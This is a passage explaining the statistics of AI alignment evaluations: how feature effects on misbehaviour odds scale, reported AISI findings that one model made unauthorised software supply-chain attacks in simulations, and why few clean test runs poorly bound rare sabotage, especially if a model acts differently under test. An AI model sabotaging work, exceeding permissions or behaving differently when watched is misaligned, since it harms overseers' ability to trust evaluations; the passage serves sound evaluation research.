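log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Here p is the chance of misbehaviour, each x records whether a feature is present, and each β measures how much that feature matters. A feature that triples the odds would raise a 2% chance of misbehaviour to about 6%, and a 50% chance to 75%. The second change looks much more alarming, although the odds triple in both cases. A threat or a shortage that seems harmless in an experiment on a well-behaved model could therefore have a large effect in an experiment on a model that is already close to misbehaving.

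*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed case of research sabotage in four frontier models. By September, AISI was reporting that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. These results do not conflict, because they concern different models and different kinds of misconduct.

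A clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks when the behaviour is rare. If a model sabotages its work in 1% of tasks, the chance that it will do so in none of 300 independent runs is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05,

so 300 clean runs make a rate above 1% unlikely but leave plenty of room for lower ones. A company that gives the model 10,000 tasks a day could still see dozens of cases daily. And the calculation assumes that the model treats the 300 test runs and the 10,000 tasks alike.
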